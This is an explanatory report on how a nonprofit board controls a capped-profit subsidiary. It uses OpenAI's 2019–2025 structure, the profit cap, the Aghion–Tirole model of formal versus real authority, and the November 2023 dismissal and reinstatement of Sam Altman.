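# Nonprofit Board Oversight of Capped-Profit Subsidiaries: Formal Control and Real Influence

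## How a charity controls a business, and why control on paper may not be enough

A charity, or nonprofit, is an organisation that is legally bound to a public purpose and has no owners to receive its profits. Some charities own large businesses. Hwang and Lund (2025) call these charities enterprise foundations, and mention the chocolate maker Hershey, which is controlled by a trust company that also manages the endowment of a school for low-income children. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. Its charitable mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped what they could earn. Since October 2025 a successor company, OpenAI Group, has run the business under the control of the charity, now called OpenAI Foundation.

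When a charity controls a business, the charity's board is supposed to keep the business true to the mission. The board's formal control is its legal right to make decisions, such as appointing the company's directors or vetoing a sale. Real influence is the ability to change what the business does, which also requires information, staff and a credible threat. A board that lacks these may have full formal control but little real influence.

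### Why a charity sets up a company

A charity usually sets up a company for financial reasons. The charity can live on gifts, loans, investment income and what it earns, but it cannot sell shares in itself, as Levitt and Chiodini explain in *Taking Care of Business*, a guide to for-profit subsidiaries. A company can sell shares, and it can also pay its staff partly in equity, which helps when it competes with ordinary firms for them.

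Tax is another reason to put a business in a separate corporation. American charities generally pay no income tax on work that serves their purpose, but they do owe it on a regular business unrelated to that purpose. If the unrelated business is large enough, the charity can lose its exemption altogether, and no rule fixes how large is too large. A separate corporation pays its own tax, which removes this risk. It also protects the charity's other assets from lawsuits against the business. Levitt and Chiodini give the example of a social service organisation that runs a day-care centre. A suit against the centre should not endanger the organisation's programmes for at-risk youth.

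How much control the charity gives up in return for investors' money varies widely. Santos, Irvin and Rajiyah (2025), in *Key Legal Considerations in Nonprofit Spinout Transactions*, list deals on which their law firm advised. In one, the Ibis Group sold a minority stake in Great Minds, a developer of school curricula, for $150 million. In another, ACT, Inc. sold its business to a new company majority-owned by an investment firm, keeping a minority interest and using the proceeds for its charitable work. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) reports that OpenAI's board concluded that gifts and grants would not pay for its mission, and looked for a structure that would allow outside investment while leaving the charity in charge.

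The subsidiary exists to bring in investors and employees with equity, which creates a difficulty because both groups then have a financial interest in what it does.

### Whom each board serves

Directors on either board owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty toward their organisation and its purpose. Carlson and Calder (2018), in *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets*, divide a charity director's duty into three parts. Care means making informed decisions after proper inquiry. Loyalty means putting the charity's interests ahead of one's own. Obedience means following the law, the mission and the governing documents.

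A charity's directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes, not to any particular person. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law* quotes the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes summaries of American law, as saying that a charity's best interests may therefore not lie in its survival. Sometimes closing it and passing its assets to another charity would serve its purposes better.

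The directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders, and may consider the interests of workers or the public only to the extent that doing so benefits shareholders financially. Venture capital investors normally add to this legal protection by taking board seats and special shares with veto rights, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). Through the board, they can hire and fire senior managers and approve the budget.

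OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a form between a charity and an ordinary company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. The statute does not require directors to put the public benefit first, and they owe no duty to the people who are supposed to enjoy it. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) may sue over how the directors balance these interests. The company must report on its public benefit to shareholders at least every two years, but it doesn't have to report to the public unless its charter or bylaws require it.

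In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled for the first time on what these duties mean in a change of control. The law firm Cooley describes the case in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was short of cash, and a committee of its directors approved a loan that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued. The court held that in a change of control, a PBC's directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, don't have to seek the best price reasonably available. It dismissed the case because the statute protects any balancing decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no sensible person would approve it.

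The ruling allows a PBC's board to put its mission above price but does little to make it do so. As Cooley points out, MPower won because the plaintiffs never alleged a failure to balance the three interests, not because the record showed that the committee had weighed them all. A charity that owns a PBC must therefore rely mainly on its own rights to protect the mission.

### A board without shareholders

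Shareholders can vote directors out, submit proposals and sue the board. Morrison (2015) argues that charities lack these checks because of their defining feature, the rule against distributing profits. Nobody is entitled to a charity's profits, so nobody owns it. Some nonprofits have voting members instead. But most states let the founders decide whether to have members, as Brakman Reiser observes in *Dismembering Civil Society*, and founders may choose a self-perpetuating board, whose directors pick their own successors. Charities that control companies typically have this kind of board.

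Because a charity has no owners, the law relies on the state attorney general to oversee it. According to an American Law Institute draft in The ALI Adviser, this role began in England, where the Crown's lawyers defended those who could not defend themselves. A charity's beneficiaries are the public at large, so no particular person was in a position to take its trustees to court. Today, an attorney general can investigate, demand documents and sue. Carlson and Calder add that most states' nonprofit statutes allow the attorney general to stop acts beyond the charity's powers, remove directors and ask a court to dissolve the corporation. These laws may also require advance notice of a merger or a sale of major assets. In California, where OpenAI does much of its business, Government Code section 12598 gives the attorney general primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets. OpenAI's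 charity is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general supervises it as well.

An attorney general supervises a charity from outside, and may not run it from day to day or override the directors' judgment on matters within their discretion. Courts generally leave alone a decision that directors made with ordinary prudence and a reasonable belief that it served the charity. A board that supervises its company weakly may therefore never face a legal challenge, although one that loots its charity is in legal trouble. Aprill and colleagues doubt that regulators with depleted budgets can intervene effectively in a case the size of OpenAI, and few other people have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court.

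### The instruments of control

A charity's strongest means of control is the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, because it covers everything the directors deal with. According to Murakami, a lawyer who advises on nonprofit subsidiaries, charities commonly secure this right by holding a majority of the voting shares or a right to name directors, with bylaws that bar changes to the company's founding documents without the charity's approval. OpenAI's 2019 structure went further by having the charity own the general partner of the business, the partner with the legal power to manage it.

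A charity with only a shareholder's rights has less control over a business than it may appear to have. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, note that shareholders decide only specific matters, such as mergers, changes to the charter and the election of directors. The directors decide everything else. If the charity objects to a product launch, it can vote to replace the directors who approved it, but it cannot vote to cancel the launch, and the product may be on sale before the new directors take their seats.

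Reserved powers fill part of this gap. They require the subsidiary to get the charity's consent for certain decisions, and they can work even where the charity lacks a majority. Aprill and colleagues describe a 2004 ruling by the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, which has its own tests of a charity's control. The ruling concerned a venture that trained teachers. A university and a company each owned half of it and chose three of its six directors, but only the university could approve the curriculum, the training materials, the instructors and the standard for completing a course. This gave the university control over the educational part of the venture, and it could negotiate the rest with the company.

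Investors can obtain a long list of such rights. MPower's lenders had the right to name seven directors, a majority, and their consent was required for new shares, new debt, mergers, charter changes, changes to the size of the board, the hiring and firing of managers and any bankruptcy filing. But a consent right only lets its holder block decisions, not make a company spend more on safety research or serve poorer patients, and it covers only the decisions listed in the agreement.

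A veto is also of little use to a board that hears about a decision afterwards. The charity can give itself information rights, which let the board receive regular reports, see records and question staff. It needs these rights more once the business has moved into a separate company because, as Levitt and Chiodini point out, the company is exempt from much of the annual public disclosure required of the charity. But the managers still choose what to put in the reports, and information rights don't provide expert staff to read them. A board without such staff may have to ask those same managers what the reports mean.

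Contracts with the charity bind the company even when its directors object, and the charity can enforce them in court. They typically license the charity's inventions to the company or let the two share offices and employees, and the charity must receive at least fair market value for whatever it supplies. A licence could give the charity real leverage if its terms let the charity withdraw something the business needs. But a charity that gets its staff, office and computers from its subsidiary under a services agreement depends on the company it is supposed to oversee.

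Dual directors sit on both boards. They give the charity early knowledge that no written report would contain, but they also owe duties to two organisations whose interests can differ, most obviously over the price of anything one sells to the other. Levitt and Chiodini advise against a complete overlap. When the same people fill both boards, it is hard to tell which organisation they are acting for, and the charity may need directors with no tie to the company to approve dealings between the two. A complete overlap also leaves nobody on the charity's side to object.

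### A model of formal and real authority

Aprill and colleagues warn that even the most careful structure is "for naught" unless the directors carry out their duties. Conscientious directors may still decide very little, and Aghion and Tirole explain why with a simple model. They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In the model, a principal holds the formal right and an agent works under the principal. One of their examples is a board and its management.

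A principal and an agent face several possible projects that look alike until somebody investigates. Some would do serious harm, so neither wants to pick one blindly. The principal makes an effort to investigate and learns the consequences of every project with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent makes a separate effort and learns them with probability e. An informed principal picks the project it likes best. An uninformed principal does better to accept an informed agent's proposal than to refuse it, as long as their interests overlap to some extent. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead.

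Suppose a part-time board learns the facts behind one decision in ten (E = 0.1), while full-time managers learn the facts behind nine in ten (e = 0.9).

| Outcome | Probability | With E = 0.1 and e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The board decides | E | 10% |
| The managers decide | (1 − E)e | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |
| Nobody makes an informed choice | (1 − E)(1 − e) | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% |

The board still has the legal right to overrule any of the managers' decisions, but in 81% of cases it approves what they propose because it knows of no better option. To have as much influence as the managers, it would have to master the facts of about 47% of decisions, which would take more than part-time work.

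Whether 81% is a bad result depends on how closely the managers' preferences match the board's. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that both prefer the same project. If α is 0.9, the managers choose something other than the board's favourite in about 8% of all decisions. If it is 0.5, they do so in about 40%. Choosing managers who believe in the mission can therefore matter as much as watching them. Paying managers in company shares works against such agreement because it draws their interests toward those of the investors.

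In Aghion and Tirole's model, E and e result from choices. The principal investigates more when the stakes are high and trust is low, and the agent shows less initiative the more often the principal is likely to interfere. Because close supervision discourages initiative, a sensible principal may accept some loss of control to have energetic subordinates. That is more reassuring for a firm that wants profitable projects than for a charity whose board exists to catch the rare project that would betray the mission.

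Two of Aghion and Tirole's extensions apply to such a board. In one, the agent can make the principal's inquiries easier by passing on what it already knows. The agent gains by doing so only if the principal's favourite project would give it more than a fraction e of the benefit it would get from its own. With e at 0.9, the managers would gain from briefing the board only if the board's choice were more than 90% as good for them as their own. Managers therefore resist the board's right to information exactly when the two sides disagree. In the other extension, the principal can delay a project to study it, but the sooner the product will become obsolete, the more cursory the study. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before they get involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report.

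Board size may also matter. When several principals share a return, each has less reason to investigate, at least where added effort does not become burdensome too quickly. Cato Institute's *Control Without Ownership* found that the boards of nonprofit hospitals are substantially larger than similar for-profit boards. A charity's directors also have no share in the company's profits, so they have only the mission to motivate them.

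### The cost of using a right

In the basic model, the principal loses nothing by overruling the agent, which is an omission that matters a great deal to a charity. No one resigns in protest, no investor withdraws, and a footnote sets aside both bargaining power and the wish to keep key staff. Aghion and Tirole sketch a version in which reversing a project already under way causes a loss, c. The principal then steps in only when leaving the project alone would cause a larger loss. If c is too high in half of the cases where the part-time board knows the facts, the board's share of decisions drops from 10% to 5%, although its legal rights are unchanged.

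In *Disobedience and Authority*, Marino, Matsusaka and Zábojník (2006) model a principal who cannot carry out a project alone and must rely on an agent who may disobey. The main sanction is dismissal, after which the principal has to find and train a replacement and the agent has to look for another job. If replacement is expensive, or if the agent does not mind leaving, the principal may have to let the agent decide, even when the agent is no better informed. In surveys of American organisations from 1996–97 and 2002, they found that workers had more autonomy where they were expensive to replace and had good jobs open to them elsewhere. The surveys covered workers in general, not chief executives answering to charities, but the logic ought to apply to a company whose value lies in a few hundred specialists whom rivals are eager to hire.

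Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999) that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so delegation inside an organisation is only an informal understanding that both sides find worth keeping. A similar understanding can develop about a charity's powers over a business. Investors put in money and employees accept shares because they believe the board will use its rights only in an emergency. The board is still legally free to use them at other times, but it may learn the consequences only after it does.

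Four questions help assess a charity's control over a business it owns. What can the charity's board decide through its power to appoint and remove directors and the actions that need its consent? What does the board know, and does it hear from anyone besides the managers early enough to act? Whom does the charity depend on for money, staff or expertise, and could that dependence make using a right too damaging? Who can hold the board accountable if it neglects the mission?

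## OpenAI's capped-profit company, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI's backers, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, announced the charity in December 2015. They intended to put in $1 billion over time and to make its research, code and patents public. Fan and Nguyen quote an interview from that month in which Altman praised the nonprofit form because it left OpenAI without a duty to shareholders. He also said he had "very little" experience with nonprofits. Donations came to only $130.5 million, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter by legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees who opposed a later restructuring.

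Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in 2026 in a lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. He said the plan changed after an OpenAI program beat an elite human player at a video game competition in August 2017 and the founders concluded that further progress would take a very big computer (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). They discussed for-profit companies as a way to pay for it. Musk did not object to the idea but wanted control and most of the economic interest. The founders couldn't agree, and Musk left the board in early 2018.

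OpenAI launched OpenAI LP, which it called a capped-profit company, in March 2019. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Most of the staff moved to the new company, which had about 100 employees working on AI capabilities, safety and policy. The nonprofit kept its board, some educational programmes and some policy work.

Sutskever later presented the arrangement as temporary. In the Stanford eCorner talk *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), he said that it would be preferable, in a sense, for OpenAI to remain a nonprofit until it completed its mission, but that data centres cost too much. He said the company would become a nonprofit again once it had paid investors and employees what it owed them.

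### The chain of companies

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership. The nonprofit wholly owned the general partner, OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the business. Investors and employees were limited partners, a role that carries little say in management.

By 2023 there were four links in the chain, which TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes.

| Entity | Owners | Role |
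|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit) | None | Its board controlled the rest |
| OpenAI GP LLC | The nonprofit | Managed the for-profit business |
| Holding company | The nonprofit, employees and investors | Owned most of the operating company |
| OpenAI Global, LLC (the operating company) | The holding company, with a minority interest for Microsoft | Ran the business |

Aprill and colleagues show the original partnership, OpenAI LP, in the holding company's position. They infer from the nonprofit's tax return that its interest in the partnership was 50% or less. The nonprofit could still manage the whole business because it held control through OpenAI GP LLC, regardless of its ownership share. The operating company also chose to be taxed as a corporation, so any income unrelated to the nonprofit's charitable purpose did not count as the nonprofit's own.

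Microsoft invested about $13 billion in the operating company, with $1 billion in 2019, more in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft's stake was significant but short of a majority. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, put the stake at 49%. Fan and Nguyen describe it as a right to up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until Microsoft had recovered a certain part of its investment, rather than as ordinary shares.

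Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board before November 2023, but it had other ways to influence the business. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the three deals gave it an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could still sell its own products. According to Piedmont Exedra, Microsoft could also place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI and take part in "major decisions" that affected how OpenAI commercialised its technology. A significant part of Microsoft's investment was cloud computing instead of cash. The nonprofit's board had the legal right to put its mission ahead of any investor's interests, but the company depended on Microsoft for the computers it needed to build its models.

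### How the cap worked

OpenAI negotiated a cap on returns with each limited partner, set as a multiple of that partner's investment. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment. Employees' returns were also capped, although Stein-Perlman, in *Info on OpenAI's "Profit Cap"*, could not establish how the cap applied to their equity.

An investor who puts in an amount I with a multiple m can receive at most m × I. Let C be the sum of these maximum claims for all investors and employees, and let V be all the value that the company ever has available to distribute. The charity receives whatever V exceeds C:

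charity's surplus = V − C if V is greater than C, and otherwise zero

TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million first-round stake, which would reach its cap after returning $1 billion. If this stake were the only claim on the company, the company would divide the money as follows.

| Value to distribute (V) | Investor receives | Charity receives |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
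| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion |

This is a simplification, because the nonprofit also had an interest in the holding company and so may have been entitled to some payment before every investor reached the cap. The full operating agreement is not public, as Not For Private Gain (2025) noted in a follow-up letter, so outsiders cannot work out the exact order of payments.

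OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples, and it seems to have done so. Stein-Perlman quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investments. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in planning documents from early 2023, aimed to earn $92 billion on its investment of about $13 billion, or roughly seven times its money. That target is consistent with a single-digit cap but doesn't show what the cap was.

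A larger investment can create a larger claim even at a lower multiple. Ten billion dollars capped at seven times adds $70 billion to C, as much as seventy of the $10 million stakes capped at 100 times. So as the company raised larger sums, the value at which the charity would begin to receive a surplus could rise while the multiples fell.

Stein-Perlman cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap was also due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, but found no acknowledgement of this change from OpenAI. If the reports were right and the increases compounded, a cap of seven times would have doubled in about four years and reached about 43 times in ten. OpenAI abolished the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

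### What the board could decide

The nonprofit's board had more formal control over the business than a majority shareholder normally has. It could cancel a product launch itself, acting through OpenAI GP LLC. *Not For Private Gain* says this control also let the attorneys general oversee the business as well as the nonprofit.

The board was also free to use its control against the investors' interests. The operating agreement put the company's duty to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Every investor and employee had to accept this. The manager could put all of the company's cash flow back into research and owed the limited partners no profit. OpenAI warned investors that they might lose everything and that it would be wise to see their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what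 role money would play after artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fried and Reiter conclude that no fiduciary duty would have stopped the directors from harming investors.

Microsoft did not see its money as a donation. Nadella testified that Microsoft was responsible to its own shareholders, negotiated the best deal it could get and wanted to protect its investment. The warning gave the board a good legal answer to a disappointed investor, but that investor could still protest or refuse to invest again.

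Other rules limited directors' financial interests. Only a minority of the board could hold stakes in the partnership at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. Altman held no equity directly, though he had a small indirect interest through an investment fund. In 2019 the board had three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five outsiders. By November 2023 the same three employees held half of the board's six seats, and Brockman was chair. The rules dealt with directors' equity, but directors can also depend on the company for a job or on its chief executive for goodwill.

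The board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licences did not cover such a system, so a declaration would have denied Microsoft access to what might be OpenAI's most valuable technology. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that one of OpenAI's safeguards was that the governance of AGI was reserved for the nonprofit. This power gave the board strong formal leverage over the company's largest investor, but the definition left much room for dispute over what counts as "most" work, and declaring AGI would have risked OpenAI's relations with its main supplier of computing power.

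The OpenAI Startup Fund lay outside this chain of control. Created in 2021, it invested in young AI companies with money from Microsoft and other outsiders. According to Fan and Nguyen, the fund was legally separate from OpenAI, and Altman controlled it until 2024. He had no financial interest in it, and OpenAI described the arrangement as temporary, but the nonprofit's rights as manager of OpenAI gave it no equivalent control over the fund.

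### What the cap did for oversight

The cap could reduce investors' pressure on the board only when they expected their returns to reach it. Suppose the $10 million stake, capped at $1 billion, would be worth $500 million with an immediate product launch and $400 million after a year of extra safety testing. The delay costs the investor $100 million, exactly as it would without a cap. But if the stake would be worth $5 billion with an immediate launch and $4 billion with a delay in the absence of a cap, the investor receives $1 billion either way and has little reason to object to the testing, apart from wanting the money sooner.

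A company that is still losing money and seeking investors is much more likely to face the first situation. TechCrunch reported complaints in 2019 that the structure was limited "in name only", and suggested that a multiple of 10 or 20 might have achieved many of the same goals. A lower cap would have brought investors to the point of indifference sooner, but it would also have made the investment less attractive, and the company existed to attract investment.

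The cap also gave the charity a financial reason to favour risk. Suppose investors are entitled to the first $100 billion. A cautious plan that is certain to produce $100 billion would leave the charity with nothing. A gamble with an even chance of producing $200 billion or nothing has the same expected total, but the charity's expected share is $50 billion. A board that cared mainly about the charity's income would prefer the gamble, an awkward incentive for an organisation founded to make AI safe. Only the directors' duty to the mission countered this incentive, and the cap did nothing to enforce that duty.

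OpenAI presented the cap in its announcement mainly as a way to share wealth, with the stated goal that most of the value the company created would benefit everyone. Altman said in 2020 that a successful AGI company might capture an almost unlimited share of future value, and that no single group of investors should have it. A cap that applies only at enormous values makes sense for that purpose. It also reassured people who might otherwise have objected to outside investment. Musk testified that the 2019 and 2021 investments had not troubled him because the returns were capped, according to The Mendocino Voice. But Aprill and colleagues understand the caps as also intended to put safety ahead of profit, and the caps could do little for safety because they gave the board no information about a new model and no say over its release.

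### What the board did not know

The 2019 restructuring made it harder for the board to know what the company was doing, because it moved the people who built and tested the models, including the safety researchers, into the company that the board was supposed to oversee. Fried and Reiter say that all of the nonprofit's employees moved, though OpenAI's announcement does not go that far. The announcement mentions no staff whose job was to inform the directors. The three outside directors who remained in November 2023 were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation, and Adam D'Angelo, a technology entrepreneur. They relied on OpenAI's executives for most of what they knew about the company.

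The best-known failure of communication concerned ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022 and which had more than 100 million users within two months. Toner testified that the board learned of the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She added that she was used to the board not being informed. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without any communication with them, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

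Toner and Zilis both gave this evidence in Musk's lawsuit, and neither is a neutral witness. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. But they have different reasons to criticise OpenAI, and their accounts agree that the board had no part in the decision.

The board had the legal right to delay ChatGPT, but it couldn't use that right before the launch because it hadn't heard about the launch beforehand. A delay might have annoyed some engineers and investors, but millions of people were soon using the chatbot, and withdrawing it then would have caused a public crisis. The board would have needed strong evidence of harm to justify doing so. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal at least receives a proposal from its agent, whereas OpenAI's board received none.

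McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, described a wider problem in her testimony. In her view, the structure was built to resist pressure from investors, but it relied on the organisation's leaders to keep the board informed. Over time, she said, the directors came to have "real doubts" that they could trust what the CEO was telling them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

OpenAI also had an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release, which might have partly made up for what the directors lacked. But it too depended on executives being honest about whether a model needed review. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered no. Murati worked with Altman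 every day and understood the technology, so if she could receive false information about a safety review, part-time directors had little chance of detecting it themselves.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in the 2023 Microsoft deal without adequately evaluating what it received in return. Musk's lawyers paid him as an expert witness, and his opinions rested on facts they asked him to assume. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. The stake's later value doesn't show whether the directors had the independent advice they needed to judge a $10 billion deal with a much larger company.

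The directors were partly responsible for how little they knew. As managers of the business, they could have demanded regular reports, required notice before every major release or hired advisers who answered only to them. Toner's remark that she was used to being left uninformed suggests that the board had put up with this for some time. By the autumn of 2023, however, the directors no longer trusted Altman, who was in charge of the reports, so better ones would have been of limited use. On 17 November the board dismissed him, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it.

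## The OpenAI board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that the board could fire him and that this was important. Five months later, directors Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo voted to fire him. The other two directors on the six-member board were Altman and Brockman. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four who had voted to fire him were leaving the board.

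### The case against Altman

Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. When he raised them with the three outside directors, they asked him for supporting screenshots. He gave them a 52-page memo that drew partly on material from Murati and began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. According to Parameter, Sutskever testified at the 2026 trial that he had told the board Altman's conduct was "not conducive" to developing safe AI.

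Murati complained that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times. McCauley testified to "repeated crisis events" and said the directors had heard that others at the company were copying Altman's dishonesty. Altman denied this, testifying that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to California Insider, and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings.

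Former directors and later reviewers disagree about how much safety had to do with the dismissal. Aprill and colleagues quote Toner's November 2023 statement that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not a wish to slow OpenAI's work. They also cite press reports that some directors thought Altman was too focused on expansion. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

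Hwang and Lund give a more personal account, in which Sutskever felt slighted when a colleague was promoted to his level. Toner had co-written a paper that praised Anthropic, a rival AI company, for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT had provoked elsewhere. Altman objected to the paper because the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating OpenAI. The directors came to believe that he was playing them off against one another.

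The board's concerns about trust and safety are hard to separate. If Altman misled colleagues about whether a model needed a safety review, as Murati said he had, the board had reason to worry about both. But much of the evidence came from two executives, one of whom had supplied material to the other, and the outside directors had no staff of their own to check it.

### Five days

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November and named Murati interim chief executive. At noon on Friday they told Altman on a video call that did not include Brockman. Fried and Reiter say that Brockman then resigned in protest, but they also cite a report that the board had first removed him as a director and demoted him. The employees' later letter, which complained of his removal from the board, supports that report. Microsoft learned of the dismissal moments before the public did. It announced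 that it remained committed to the partnership.

Over the weekend, investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital campaigned for Altman's return, and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board on his behalf. Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going in a good or a bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. The four directors told employees that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would join it, with colleagues, to lead a new AI research team.

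On Monday 20 November nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Hwang and Lund count 730 signatures from a staff of 770, while Fried and Reiter give 700. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever announced the same day that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

Hwang and Lund place Microsoft's announcement a few hours after the letter. Fried and Reiter cite a Microsoft statement dated 19 November. That date fits better with the letter, which already said the signatories would go to Microsoft. This order matters because it means employees had somewhere to go before they threatened to leave.

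On Wednesday 22 November the board agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo stayed as a director, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft received the right to send a non-voting observer, which it gave up in 2024 because of antitrust concerns. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

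### What the board had the right to do

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation gave the nonprofit's directors the exclusive right to elect and remove one another, so four of the six could remove Altman from the board. As managers of the business, they could also dismiss him as chief executive. Investors had no vote on either decision. Nadella complained about this on 20 November, saying that Microsoft "would definitely want some governance changes" because it was not good for changes to happen without Microsoft "being in the loop" (Fortune (2023)).

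Schizer, Musk's expert witness, testified that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is among a charity board's most important responsibilities, and that a board may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice reports that he also thought no board should accept false statements about a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. This opinion too rested on assumed facts, but WilmerHale, working for the replacement board, also found that the dismissal was within the directors' discretion.

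One legal argument that weekend was over whether the directors could let OpenAI collapse. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them, "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. This would be a surprising position for a director of an ordinary company, but charity law gives it some support, because closing a charity can sometimes serve its purposes.

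Toner's legal point was stronger than her practical one. Destroying OpenAI would have served the mission only if the work had then stopped or passed to more careful people. After Microsoft's offer, the same people would probably have built the same systems for a company that no charity controlled.

The directors also needed the cooperation of people they had no legal power to compel. They could appoint a chief executive, but they couldn't make engineers work for him, stop Microsoft from hiring those engineers, or require investors to keep buying shares.

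### The employees and their shares

When the board acted, OpenAI's employees were waiting for a chance to sell some of their shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes the sale, to Thrive Capital, which closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Employees had had few earlier opportunities to sell, and after the dismissal outside investors began to pull out of such purchases and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero.

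The people who signed the letter also had little to fear from leaving, because Microsoft had assured them all of jobs and the market for skilled AI developers was booming. Aprill and colleagues comment that the letter might have meant more if its signers had not stood to gain financially.

It is still hard to tell how much the shares mattered. Employees paid only in salary would also have had reason to oppose a board that seemed ready to let their employer fail. Some signatories were surely loyal to Altman, and some may have signed because everyone around them had. Comparing employees who held a lot of equity with those who held little might have separated these motives, but about 95% of the staff signed the letter, which leaves almost no variation to compare.

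Signing the letter did not always mean trusting Altman. Murati had supplied evidence against him and Sutskever had written the memo, yet both signed. Murati testified that she supported Altman's return because she believed the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Once most employees are threatening to leave, even someone who agrees with the board has a reason to join them, because staying at an empty company protects neither the mission nor the value of the shares.

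### Microsoft and the other investors

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites an interview in which Altman accepted that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. But Microsoft also depended on OpenAI, and cutting off its computers would have damaged Microsoft's own products. Nadella described "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and called the decision to invest a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself (GeekWire).

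Offering jobs to OpenAI's staff was a much better move for Microsoft, which already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. If the researchers came too, Microsoft would have most of what made OpenAI valuable, without the nonprofit. Courthouse News reports that Nadella said he wanted to reassure customers and keep Altman and Brockman from starting a company or joining Google or Musk's AI company, xAI.

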